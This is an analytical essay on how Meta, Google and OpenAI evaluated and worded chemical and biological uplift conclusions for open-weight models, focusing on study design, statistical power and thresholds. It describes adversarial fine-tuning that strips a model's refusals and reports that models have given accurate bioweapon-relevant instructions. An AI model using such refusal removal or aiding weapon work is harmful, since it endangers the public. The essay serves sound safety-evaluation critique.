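# What the Llama 3, Gemma and gpt-oss reports concluded about chemical and biological capability

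## What is a chemical or biological capability conclusion, and what could support one?

When a company releases a large language model, it usually publishes a technical report or "model card" with it. Many of these documents contain a capability conclusion, which is a judgment about whether the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Developers cite this conclusion as a reason to release the model, so it matters what kind of evidence supports it.

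Meta, Google and OpenAI have all published conclusions of this kind for open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download, run and modify. Meta released the first Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in April 2024. It added a 405-billion-parameter model in July with the Llama 3.1 update, and all the results in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) are for the July versions. Google released the first of its smaller Gemma models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, in February 2024. Gemma 2 added a 27-billion-parameter model that summer, and the family has since reached a fourth generation. OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes on 5 August 2025, and its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives their actual parameter counts as 116.8 and 20.9 billion.

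### Why open weights raise the standard of proof

A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, block accounts, add filters or withdraw the model altogether. It can no longer do most of this once the model's weights are public. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the developer cannot recall downloaded copies and, by default, cannot see how people use them. Users can also fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on examples they choose, to remove its habit of refusing harmful requests. OpenAI acknowledges in the gpt-oss model card that a determined attacker could train the refusals away or train the model directly for harm, and that OpenAI could neither add safeguards afterwards nor revoke access.

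So releasing an open-weight model on the basis of a mistaken conclusion cannot be undone. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a document from the Beijing developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, that testers should measure what a skilled and well-funded actor could extract from the weights, because the model as shipped is only one of the versions that will circulate. Most users lack the skill to modify a model, but one competent team can do it and upload the result for everyone else. Tse and colleagues add that ordinary testing of the shipped version gives only a lower bound on the worst case, while testing deliberately modified copies gets closer to an upper bound. They also want developers to treat an open model as having crossed a danger threshold at a lower measured capability than a closed one.

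### Four claims that sound alike

"This model poses little chemical or biological danger" can mean any of the following:

- The model knows little that a weapon-maker would need.
- The model refuses to share what it knows.
- The model does not help a person much.
- The model adds little to what people can already get elsewhere.

A model can satisfy one of these and fail the rest, and each needs its own evidence.

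To find out whether a model knows little, testers use a knowledge test, in which they question the model with no human user involved. Some questions are closed-ended, with fixed answer options, so software can score them. Others are expert-graded, which means the model writes an open answer and specialists score it, or another model does, using a rubric that specialists wrote or checked. Many questions are harmless stand-ins, such as asking why an ordinary laboratory procedure failed.

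To measure refusal, testers send harmful requests and count how often the model declines. In a typical result, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam, a recent open-weight model, refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. This is useful to a business that wants to run Beam unmodified, but nearly worthless as evidence about an attacker. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of earlier open releases, citing the Llama 3 and Gemma reports as examples, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the OpenAI study behind the decision to release gpt-oss. They produced a copy of gpt-oss that refused almost nothing and kept its general ability.

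Refusals can also make a knowledge test understate a model's capability. The released gpt-oss scored zero on one set of long biological-risk questions because it refused to answer, while the modified copy scored above the human specialists.

A model's uplift is how much better someone does a task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. The direct evidence for uplift is a comparison of people with and without the model. Before running one, evaluators have to decide which people to test, which task to set, and how often people must succeed. For example, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) specifies a user with minimal technical training, a weapon capable of at least 100 casualties, and success across users at a stated frequency (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

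Whether language models appear to help novices with biology can depend on the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices solved biology problems at a computer, and those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, reported on 153 novices who spent eight weeks in a real laboratory. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. Participants in both laboratory groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Because the first study measured uplift in answers and the second in working laboratory products, a developer who writes "no significant uplift" should say which kind of task was tested.

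### Absolute and marginal risk

Marginal risk is the danger a release adds to what is already available, while absolute risk is the danger the model poses in itself. The claim that a model adds little to what exists is about marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues built their framework for judging open models around marginal risk, reasoning that a model which repeats what anyone can find on the web has not made the world more dangerous. They applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse, covering harms from phishing to bioweapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six.

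Evidence for a marginal claim comes from running the same tests on other models and, ideally, from a comparison with plain web search. Much hangs on the choice of comparison. If a new open model merely matches another open model, little has changed. If it matches a closed one, something may have, since the closed model's owner can still monitor and block its users. (Kapoor and colleagues warn against overrating this: safeguards on closed models fail too.)

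The marginal question can also miss risk that builds up over many releases. Suppose each of ten open models scores two points higher on some test than the best open model before it. Every developer can truthfully report a negligible addition, but the tenth model scores twenty points higher than the best open model before the first. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem and conclude that developers of open models also have to consider absolute risk. The gpt-oss model card therefore asks both whether an attacker could bring the model up to OpenAI's danger threshold and whether the release would advance what open models can do.

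### Why a bad score can count for more than a good one

Much of the evidence in reports of this kind comes from knowledge tests, which are better at showing that a capability is missing than that it is present. A garage might use a written exam to judge whether a job applicant could talk a stranger through replacing a car's timing belt over the phone. An applicant who doesn't know which parts come off first, or how to line up the timing marks, will not get the stranger through the job. A perfect score is much weaker evidence that the applicant could do it, because the exam doesn't test how they would cope if the stranger stripped a bolt, described a noise badly or gave up after an hour.

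A model's poor test score is evidence that it lacks a chemical or biological capability only under certain conditions. The questions must test knowledge that the task requires and that could not simply be looked up. The model must also have been trying to answer, since a refusal is not evidence of ignorance, and it must have had the tools and reference material that would be available in real use.

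For language models, this last condition is called elicitation, which means drawing out everything the model can do before trusting a low score. Testers do it by removing refusals, supplying tools such as web search, allowing long reasoning, and training the model further on relevant material. It is hard to know when they have done enough. Wallace and colleagues went further than most, using OpenAI's own training methods and a budget they reported to be in the millions of dollars. They still list ways they may have fallen short, including small training sets, simple tools, and the possibility that an attacker could restore knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

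There is still a good case for testing knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), the paper behind a widely used public question set, responds to the objection that the real obstacles lie elsewhere, such as in getting equipment. It argues that laboratory automation and outsourcing may lower those obstacles, that some kinds of knowledge help people get around them, and that knowledge of worse threats raises the expected harm even if the obstacles remain. These are good reasons to treat a high score as a warning, but it does not demonstrate that anyone would succeed.

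One remedy is for developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, as McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. A knowledge test with strong elicitation may be enough to rule out a capability, but a developer needs evidence about people to conclude that a model helps them.

### Baselines, thresholds and intervals

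A score of 40% means little unless the reader knows how hard the questions were. Evaluators usually compare it with an expert baseline, which is the score of human specialists on the same questions. This baseline can be calculated in more than one way. For one question set, OpenAI reports a score of 63% for the 80th-percentile specialist, who did at least as well as about four in five of the others. It also reports a "consensus" score of 80%, based on the specialists' most common answer to each question. Every model OpenAI tested scored between the two, beating the first baseline but falling short of the second. Expert panels also tend to be small. On another set the baseline came from 12 people, so the 80th percentile depended on how the best two or three happened to do.

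A threshold is the level at which a developer would change its conclusion, and it can refer to either a capability or a test score. A model meets OpenAI's threshold for High capability if it gives novices meaningful counterfactual help (help they would not otherwise have had) in creating known biological or chemical threats. The pass marks on OpenAI's question sets are only "indicative", so it takes judgement to decide from a score whether the model would give novices that help.

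Scores also vary with the choice of questions, so a model that gets 50 out of 100 right might have got 44 or 57 on another hundred of the same kind. A 95% confidence interval expresses this variation as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true value 95% of the time over many repetitions. The interval runs from roughly 40% to 60% for 50 out of 100, and from roughly 45% to 55% for 200 out of 400. When two models' intervals overlap heavily, the test has not shown which is better.

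### "No effect found" and "the effect is small"

The same arithmetic applies to comparisons of people, where it most weakens confident conclusions. Researchers call a difference "not statistically significant" when chance alone could easily have produced it. That can happen because the true effect is tiny or because the study was too small to detect a large one. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* recounts an exercise in which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, split 15 teams between the internet alone and the internet plus a language model. RAND found no significant difference in the quality of their plans, but with 15 teams only a very large difference would have shown up.

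The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is a better study, and it illustrates the point more clearly because they published the numbers needed to check it. Four of 77 people with language models finished the main sequence, compared with five of 76 without. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, which suggests no benefit, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with the models cutting the success rate from 6.6% to about a quarter of that, or raising it to about 17%.

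So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. They calculate that, at the rates they actually saw, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A study's minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference it would be likely to find, customarily with a probability of 80%. Here it was more than a tripling of the odds. Other results suggested that models gave some help. People with models got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and a statistical model pooling all the tasks put the likely effect at 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues call this modest, but statistics can't settle whether an effect of 2.6 times would be modest for a weapon.

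To show that an effect is small, researchers have to state beforehand how large an effect they could tolerate, then run a study precise enough for the whole confidence interval to fall below that limit. This can require a large study. By the standard formula, a trial would need around 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 6.6% to 9.9%, a 50% relative increase.

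## How did each report word its conclusion?

None of the three companies worded its conclusion as "no meaningful uplift". Meta used "meaningfully" only in the question it set itself, whether Llama 3 could "meaningfully increase the capabilities of actors to plan such attacks", and answered with a different adjective. OpenAI used "meaningful" in its definition of High capability. In its conclusion about chemical and biological risk, Google described Gemma 3's knowledge and didn't mention uplift.

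### Seven claims

In its July 2024 report on Llama 3, Meta describes a study in which small teams planned fictitious attacks with and without the model. Meta found "no significant uplift in performance", and says this also held when it looked separately at the 70B and 405B models and at chemical and biological scenarios. After checking the results with specialists, Meta judged that releasing the models carries "a low risk" of increasing "ecosystem risk" from chemical or biological attacks.

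That judgement is oddly worded, because Meta puts a low probability on an increase in risk without saying how large the increase might be. Meta also doesn't define "ecosystem risk", which presumably means the overall danger from everything already in circulation. The judgement goes beyond what the study tested, since it is about attacks and the teams only wrote plans.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) also makes two claims. The first is that Google's evaluation, a set of multiple-choice questions, "suggests" that the models' knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks "is low". Google gives neither a score nor a threshold for "low", so a reader can't tell what the word means here. The second is a belief that the release "will have a negligible effect on the overall risk landscape", given how many "larger powerful open models" people can already download.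 This claim is about marginal risk from misuse of every kind, and it covers chemical and biological weapons only by implication.

Size is a weak argument for that second claim, because Google presents Gemma 3 as a model that beats larger ones. The same report includes a ranking from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models. Gemma 3's 27-billion-parameter version scored 1338, ahead of two much larger open models, DeepSeek-V3 (1318) and Llama 3.1 405B (1269), but behind another larger one, DeepSeek-R1 (1363). Chat preferences and parameter counts are both poor measures of biological capability. To support "negligible", Google would have needed to test those other models on its chemical and biological questions and publish the scores side by side.

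OpenAI states that the default gpt-oss 120b model "does not reach our indicative thresholds for High capability". It also trained a copy of the model further to imitate what a skilled attacker might do, and did not release that copy. OpenAI reports that its Safety Advisory Group concluded that this adversarially fine-tuned version "did not reach High capability" either. OpenAI also claims that releasing gpt-oss is unlikely to significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

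A model can be quite capable and still fall below OpenAI's High threshold. OpenAI credits the fine-tuned version with "notable strength" on written questions about biology and harm scenarios, and Wallace and colleagues note that o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, was also below High. "Did not reach High" is therefore a different claim from Google's, which is that Gemma has little knowledge in this area.

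The table sets out the seven claims by what each one specifies.

| Claim | Version of the model | User | Compared with | Threshold | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3: "no significant uplift" | 70B and 405B, with web search and other tools | Two-person teams of low or moderate skill | Teams with the internet only | Statistical significance | None |
| Llama 3: "low risk" of increasing "ecosystem risk" | All Llama 3 models | Not named | The world without the release (implied) | None | "we assess" |
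| Gemma 3: knowledge "is low" | Instruction-tuned models | None | Nothing stated | None | "suggests" |
| Gemma 3: "negligible effect" on risk | The whole release | Not named | Larger open models | None | "we believe" |
| gpt-oss: below "indicative thresholds" | Default 120b | Novices, in the definition of High | What novices could do otherwise | High capability | "indicative" |
| gpt-oss: "did not reach High capability" | Adversarially fine-tuned 120b | Novices, in the definition of High | What novices could do otherwise | High capability | None |
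| gpt-oss: no significant advance in biology | 120b, default and fine-tuned | None | DeepSeek R1-0528, Qwen 3 Thinking, Kimi K2 | "Significantly", undefined | "unlikely" in one place, a plain "no" in another |

Only the Llama 3 report's claim comes from watching people use a model. OpenAI defines its threshold in terms of novices, but its evidence consists largely of question sets that no novice took part in, so someone had to judge what the scores would mean for a novice. OpenAI also considers an attacker who modifies the weights, and describes this person in more detail, as technically skilled, with a large computing budget and the ability to collect specialist data.

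The two companies' claims about uplift also cover different subjects. OpenAI's High threshold covers both biology and chemistry, but its claim about advancing the frontier is only about biology.

### Two meanings of "significant"

The word "significant" appears in Meta's main finding and, as "significantly", in OpenAI's claim about the frontier, with a different meaning in each.

The "significant" in "no significant uplift" almost certainly means statistically significant. The phrase comes from what Meta calls a quantitative analysis, and Meta says it calculated beforehand how large a sample the analysis would need. Readers therefore can't tell from the phrase whether the difference between the teams was small.

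Someone who hears that a new road made "no significant difference" to traffic will assume that traffic is about the same. Readers may take Meta's wording about chemical and biological uplift the same way, because Meta goes on to call the risk low. That conclusion follows only if the study would have detected any uplift large enough to worry about. In the same report, Meta writes that participants using the 405B model in a separate study of cyberattacks "demonstrated insignificant uplift". This wording is even closer to the everyday meaning, since it sounds as if Meta measured an uplift and found it to be tiny.

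OpenAI uses "significantly" to mean "substantially". Wallace and colleagues write in the abstract that gpt-oss "does not substantially advance the frontier", and repeat the claim in the introduction as "does not significantly advance frontier capabilities". When they mean statistical significance, they say so, as when they report that both the default and the fine-tuned gpt-oss were "statistically significantly better" than the competing open models on one test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols.

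A reader with some training in statistics could misread "does not significantly advance" as meaning that OpenAI found no reliable difference between gpt-oss and other open models. OpenAI did find one on at least one test, but judged that it mattered little overall. That judgement may well be right, but OpenAI doesn't say how large an advance would have counted as significant.

Researchers can avoid the ambiguity by setting two thresholds in advance. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a team mostly from Amazon counts uplift as "material" only if the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level and is at least a tenth of the scoring range. If specialists estimate a plan's chance of success from 0 to 100%, the difference must be at least ten percentage points. A study large enough to make a two-point gain statistically significant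 would therefore still find no material uplift.

Suppose instead that plans made with a model score 15 points higher, but the study is so small that chance could explain the difference. The result fails the first test, so the researchers again report no material uplift, even though their best estimate is above the limit they set. "No material uplift" is informative only if they also say which of the two tests the result failed.

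### "No", "unlikely" and "may marginally increase"

OpenAI asked whether releasing gpt-oss would significantly advance the frontier of biological capability in open models, and it gave differently worded answers. In the introduction to the model card, OpenAI writes, "We found that the answer is no". A few pages later, it writes that it believes a significant advance is "unlikely". In the accompanying paper, Wallace and colleagues write that gpt-oss "may marginally increase biological capabilities" and that its release "may contribute a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities".

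These statements can both be correct, because a small advance is not a significant one in OpenAI's sense. But someone who reads only the card's introduction would see the "no" and miss what the paper's abstract says, which is that OpenAI thinks the release may have added something. The model card hints at this later, where OpenAI says gpt-oss-120b had the highest scores on "select biosecurity evaluations" and that no open model was consistently ahead.

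OpenAI also gives different reasons for the two answers. For "no", it says that on most tests at least one existing open model, as released, "comes near to matching" the adversarially fine-tuned gpt-oss, which means the fine-tuned version was ahead. For "unlikely", it says that on most tests another open model scores "at or near gpt-oss-120b", without mentioning fine-tuning. The paper makes clear that the closest matches are with gpt-oss before the extra biological training. Since an attacker can do that training, the comparison with the fine-tuned version is more demanding, and it is odd that OpenAI used its most confident word, "no", for that comparison.

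"Marginally" also has two meanings. A marginal increase is usually a small one, but marginal risk is the risk added to what already exists, and it can be large. Wallace and colleagues use the word in both senses, since they also conclude that gpt-oss poses "minimal marginal risk" compared with existing open models, where "minimal" describes the size. Their clearest phrasing is probably "a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities", which covers both the addition and their rough estimate of its size.

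The paper states that it does not aim to make a final determination of the risk, which it describes as a wider process that also involves weighing threat models and safeguards. The card reports the outcome of that process, which explains some of the difference in tone, but OpenAI could still have put "may marginally increase" in the card's introduction.

### How the wording changed between releases

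Meta described its test before it published a result. In the model card for the first Llama 3 models, the 8B and 70B versions released in April 2024, Meta says that outside experts conducted an "uplift test" to measure how far the model could provide expert knowledge and "reduce barriers to potential CBRNE misuse" compared with web search. The card doesn't give the result, so readers had to infer from the models' release that it was reassuring.

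The July report added the finding and the "low risk" judgement. It also narrowed the subject from CBRNE, which includes radiological and nuclear weapons and explosives, to chemical and biological weapons.

The wording had changed again by Llama 4. Meta lists "CBRNE [...] helpfulness" among the critical risk areas to which it gives extra attention, in a passage of the model card reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, part of a service that tracks changes to companies' documents. Helpfulness and uplift call for different tests, because helpfulness in this sense is a property of the model's answers, while uplift depends on what a person manages to do with them.

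Google DeepMind says it had evaluated earlier Gemma models for capabilities relevant to extreme risks. But for Gemma 3 it chose a "streamlined" set of evaluations, reasoning that a thorough evaluation of a more capable model "often provides sufficient assurance for less capable ones". It added the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear questions because Gemma 3 had improved in science and technology.

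That reasoning is sound if the stronger model was considered acceptable because it couldn't do something dangerous, since a weaker model probably can't do it either. It fails if the stronger model was acceptable partly because its owner could filter and monitor its use. Google doesn't say which kind of assurance it relied on for Gemma 3.

In 2025, OpenAI added the version of the model to its conclusion. Wallace and colleagues present this as a correction to earlier open releases, which they say relied on refusal rates. However, Meta based its conclusion about chemical and biological weapons on its planning study.

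### What a fully specified conclusion would say

Developers' safety frameworks, the policies in which they say what level of capability would change their decisions, might be expected to fill the gaps in the table. The team behind the *Threshold Exceedance Framework* compared several of these in 2026 and found that they define the threshold differently. OpenAI's refers to "novice actors" and Amazon's to a "non-subject matter expert". For Meta, the comparison gives a baseline of "textbooks, internet, existing AI", which is a harder baseline to beat than the internet-only condition in the Llama 3 study. A model could help people a good deal compared with a search engine and still add nothing to what existing AI offers. (The comparison cites a 2026 document for Meta, so this baseline can't be assumed to lie behind the 2024 conclusion.)

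The largest gap is reliability, meaning how often a user would have to succeed. By the team's count, only Amazon's framework has an explicit reliability criterion for these weapons; OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's and Meta's have none. Most of the team work or have worked at Amazon, and their criteria closely follow the wording of Amazon's framework, so its good result is unsurprising. The omission is still a real problem, because "meaningful counterfactual uplift" could describe helping one novice in two or one in a thousand, which are very different dangers.

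A second proposal concerns how researchers report a conclusion once they have reached it. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, ask a leading machine-learning conference to require a "scope statement" with every such claim. It would specify:

- which system the researchers evaluated, for example the launch version or a copy with its refusals relaxed
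- the environment, such as an offline test or live use
- the components involved, including how they drew out answers and scored them
- the uncertainty that remains

They also want authors to "right-scale" a claim, which means weakening it until it fits the evidence that others can examine. Authors who can't show their test materials even to a confidential panel could describe what they saw but couldn't use it to claim that a model is below a threshold. The proposal is for conference papers and wouldn't bind companies' model cards, but the same practice would suit them.

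Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate this with an invented model, "Frontier-7B", which does not exceed a "medium uplift" threshold on 2,400 internal prompts. In the scope statement, the researchers say they tested a launch candidate offline, with refusals relaxed and other safeguards off, and didn't let it act as an agent with tools. They also say they had not estimated the error rate of the model that graded the answers. An imagined review panel then adds that this grading model disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample.

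This is far more informative than "is low", and yet it has a serious flaw. The example makes a claim about uplift from prompts alone, with no human user, and nothing in the four-part statement would force the authors to notice. A chemical or biological conclusion needs the user and the comparison as well, which is where the Amazon-led criteria help. Putting the two proposals together, Meta's finding might have read like this, with brackets for what its conclusion leaves out:

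> In a six-hour exercise, two-person teams using Llama 3 70B or 405B with web search [and refusals on or off] wrote plans for chemical or biological attacks. Specialists scored these plans [d] points [higher or lower] than plans by teams with the internet alone (95% confidence interval [a] to [b]). We had decided before the exercise that a difference of [m] points would matter. Nobody tried to carry out any of the plans.

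"No significant uplift" means only that the interval from a to b includes zero, or something close to that. Whether the risk is low depends mainly on whether b is smaller than m.

The Gemma 3 report omits almost all the details a full conclusion would need: the number of questions, the models' scores, the specialists' scores on the same questions, and the score at which Google would have worried. The gpt-oss report gives far more detail, including the model version, the attacker's resources and the rival models. But it doesn't give a rule, fixed in advance, for which test results would have led OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group to conclude that a novice could get meaningful help.

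## Could Meta's planning exercise show that Llama 3 gives no significant uplift?

Meta's evidence on chemical and biological weapons, in section 5.4.5 of its Llama 3 report, is a set of attack plans, written with and without Llama 3, that experts scored. The section doesn't report how many biology or chemistry questions the models answer correctly.

Whether those scores can show that uplift is small depends on how many teams took part, and Meta doesn't say.

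### How the exercise worked

Each team of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious biological or chemical attack. Meta calls the teams with no formal training low-skill, and those with some training and practical experience in science or operations moderate-skill. The scenarios covered the stages from acquiring an agent to delivering it, and Meta designed them to draw out detail about practical obstacles such as restricted materials, laboratory procedure and the risk of detection.

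Control teams had only the internet. The other teams also had a version of Llama 3 that could search the web, read PDFs, run code and retrieve passages from hundreds of scientific papers that Meta had loaded beforehand.

These choices are mostly to Meta's credit. An attacker without Llama 3 would still have the internet, so the comparison is realistic. The tools were generous by the standards of mid-2024. If anything, preloading papers for only one group should have widened the gap, which makes a finding of no gap more reassuring.

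Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored each plan at four stages, on measures such as scientific accuracy, detail and probability of success. They reached their final scores through a Delphi process. In a typical Delphi process, experts score separately, see a summary of their colleagues' scores and reasons, and then revise their own scores, often over several rounds and without knowing who said what. This stops one harsh or senior expert from dominating and makes the scores less erratic, which helps a study detect differences. It can't correct an error that all the experts share, such as giving too much credit to a fluently written plan.

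Meta then pooled the stage scores into one comprehensive score, which could hide a gain at a single stage. Suppose a plan scores 7, 7, 7 and 2 out of ten at the four stages, and the model raises the 2 to a 6. That may give a hopeless plan some chance of working, but the average rises only from 5.75 to 6.75. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, the Amazon-led team instead tested each stage separately and could count a large enough gain at any one of them. This required a stricter significance test, because making more comparisons raises the odds that one will look significant by chance.

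### What Meta left out

Meta's report does not give:

- the number of teams, or how they divided between conditions and skill levels
- the scores in either condition
- the size of the difference, or even which group did better
- a confidence interval
- the assumptions behind the power analysis it mentions, which is the calculation of how many teams a study needs
- whether the model could refuse the teams' requests

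Meta's report also doesn't say whether the experts knew which plans came from teams with Llama 3, or how Meta kept control teams away from other chatbots. The Amazon-led team hid the source of the plans from its own experts. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed people who had run similar studies and warn that control groups can end up using AI features in search engines, which would shrink the measured difference between the groups.

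Meta's other documents don't fill these gaps. Meta's April 2024 model card and its July card for Llama 3.1 both mention uplift testing but give no result. *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, Meta's card for two much smaller models, says that the testing of the 70B and 405B models "also applies" to them. That is a reasonable inference, since weaker models should help less, and Meta had released the larger models' weights too, so it wasn't relying on safeguards that only a hosted model has. But any weakness in the original exercise also weakens the conclusion about the smaller models.

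Meta's *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024), the announcement that accompanied Llama 3.1, words the finding differently from the technical report, saying that Meta has "not detected a meaningful uplift" from the 405B model. "Not detected" is the more careful phrase because it leaves open what the test could have missed, but Meta never states what would count as "meaningful". The announcement also says the testing examined whether people could "plan or carry out attacks", although the exercise ended with written plans.

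One important omission is any account of refusals. If Llama 3 refused some requests, the teams using it lost part of their six hours, and the comparison understates what they could have done with a version that didn't refuse. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024) criticises Meta for apparently testing only the version it had trained to be safe. The Center, an American advocacy group that wanted licensing for the most powerful models, noted that researchers had already stripped the safeguards from Llama 2 for about $200.

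This is an inference from Meta's silence, and Meta may have used a version that didn't refuse. But Meta also published the pre-trained models, which had not been trained to refuse. An exercise with a model that refused would have left out a version that anyone could download on the day of release.

RAND researchers later questioned Llama 3.1 405B and two closed models. Their paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reports that the models gave accurate instructions, so refusals evidently didn't stop a determined questioner. These dialogues show what a model will write, but not how much better a person would do with it than with the internet, which is what Meta set out to measure.

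Meta has good reasons to keep the scenarios, the plans and the detailed scoring guide private, because publishing them could help an attacker. But disclosing the number of teams or the width of a confidence interval wouldn't help an attacker, and the Amazon-led team published its group sizes for a very similar exercise. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer show sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the report.

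### How large an uplift could the exercise have missed?

A standard formula gives the minimum detectable effect of a comparison between two groups. With *n* teams in each group, a 5% significance test and an 80% chance of detection, it is about

2.8 × √(2/*n*) standard deviations.

The standard deviation measures how much scores vary from team to team. The 2.8 is the sum of two values from the bell curve, 1.96 for the 5% test and 0.84 for the 80% chance of detection. The smallest detectable effect shrinks as *n* grows because averages over more teams vary less.

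Meta hasn't published the sample size, so the group sizes in this table are assumptions. The third column gives, for each effect, the share of control teams that an average team with Llama 3 would outscore if scores follow a bell curve. The last column shows what would remain uncertain even if the two groups had tied exactly.

| Teams per group (assumed) | Minimum detectable effect, in standard deviations | Control teams outscored by an average Llama 3 team | 95% confidence interval after an exact tie |
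|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 89% | −0.88 to 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 81% | −0.62 to 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 71% | −0.39 to 0.39 |
| 400 | 0.20 | 58% | −0.14 to 0.14 |

Twenty teams per group would mean 80 people, which is a substantial exercise to organise. It would still be likely to find a difference only if Llama 3 lifted the average team above about four-fifths of the control teams. If scores out of 100 had a standard deviation of 15 points, that would be a gain of about 13 points. A gain of half a standard deviation, or 7.5 points, would show up as significant only about 35% of the time. (The formula slightly flatters small groups, so the true position would be a little worse.)

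Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that Llama 3 adds nothing to plans or that it improves them by half a standard deviation. With 20 teams per group, the exercise would show no significant difference 95% of the time in the first case and about 65% of the time in the second. That result should therefore raise their confidence that Llama 3 adds nothing from 50% to only about 59%. If the alternative were a gain of a full standard deviation, the same result would raise it to about 89%. An exercise of this size can give good evidence against a large improvement, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

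The closest precedent for Meta's design is the RAND exercise described earlier, which Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) reported in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*, the main comparison was between eight teams with a model and four without, and three extra teams had different backgrounds. For groups of eight and four, the minimum detectable effect is about 1.7 standard deviations, so the average assisted team would have had to beat about 96% of unassisted teams for the study to reliably detect a difference.

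The Amazon-led study had 527 participants across four kinds of weapon. For biology, it compared 49 people who planned with a model from the start to 90 who planned without one. Those group sizes give a minimum detectable effect of about 0.5, and the stricter significance test raises it. Meta's exercise could have been as small as RAND's or as large as Amazon's.

Meta says it ran a preliminary study with a "robust power analysis" to ensure that its sample was "sufficient for statistical analysis". Many evaluators skip the power analysis, so this is a point in Meta's favour. However, a power analysis starts from the size of effect that the researchers want to be able to detect, and Meta doesn't state one. A sample large enough to detect a gain of one standard deviation can be far too small to detect a gain a third that size. Such calculations can also go wrong, as they did in the laboratory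 trial by Hong and colleagues.

Even a large study can miss rare successes if it compares averages. If a model enabled one team in a hundred to produce an excellent plan, the average score would barely move. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a paper on a small laboratory pilot, suggests as a rule of thumb that researchers choose the size of the group with AI based on how persistent an attacker is likely to be. If an attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after a recent failure, researchers should start with at least 100 people, so that they have a chance of seeing successes that happen about 1% of the time. With 20 teams, the chance of seeing at least one such success is 18%, and with 100 it is 63%. No company should be expected to catch every rare success, but the chance of missing them is a reason for Meta to publish the best plans' scores as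 well as the averages.

### Does the result hold for each model and each weapon type?

Meta also checked the 70B and 405B models separately, and did the same for chemical and biological scenarios. Each of these four checks uses part of the same data, and a smaller sample makes it easier to find no significant difference, so they are not four further confirmations of Meta's result.

If half of the assumed 20 teams in each group had a chemical scenario and half a biological one, a comparison within either type would have 10 teams per group, and the minimum detectable effect would rise from 0.89 to 1.25. If 10 teams used each model size and Meta compared each set of 10 with all 20 control teams, the minimum detectable effect would be about 1.08.

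Suppose Llama 3 improved both chemical and biological plans by half a standard deviation. With 10 teams per group, each comparison would have about an 80% chance of missing the improvement. Both would miss it about two times in three, and Meta could then truthfully report no significant uplift in either chemistry or biology.

Meta was right to look at the two kinds of weapon separately, since a model can help with one and not another. The Amazon-led team found material uplift only for radiological weapons, and the least concerning results for biological ones. Pooling all four kinds could have hidden the radiological result. But checking subgroups is useful only when each is large enough to be a study in its own right, and the Amazon-led team had recruited between 35 and 49 people per group for each kind of weapon.

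Meta doesn't say whether the result held for low-skill and moderate-skill teams separately. Safety frameworks mostly focus on novices, so this would have been one of the more useful breakdowns. If the model helped low-skill teams a lot and moderate-skill teams hardly at all, the combined score would show only a modest gain.

### From similar plans to a low release risk

Even if the exercise had been large enough to show that the plans were practically the same, Meta would have needed further support for its judgement that releasing the models carried a "low risk".

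Writing a plan in six hours is a different task from carrying one out. A model might help little with planning but much more over months of failed experiments, when someone needs to know what went wrong. It might also improve plans greatly without helping anyone in the laboratory. Many of the people McCaslin and colleagues interviewed considered paper plans "highly dubious" as a stand-in for real threats. The experts' estimates of success are also forecasts that no one can check against an attack. The Amazon-led study acknowledges that this applies to its own work too.

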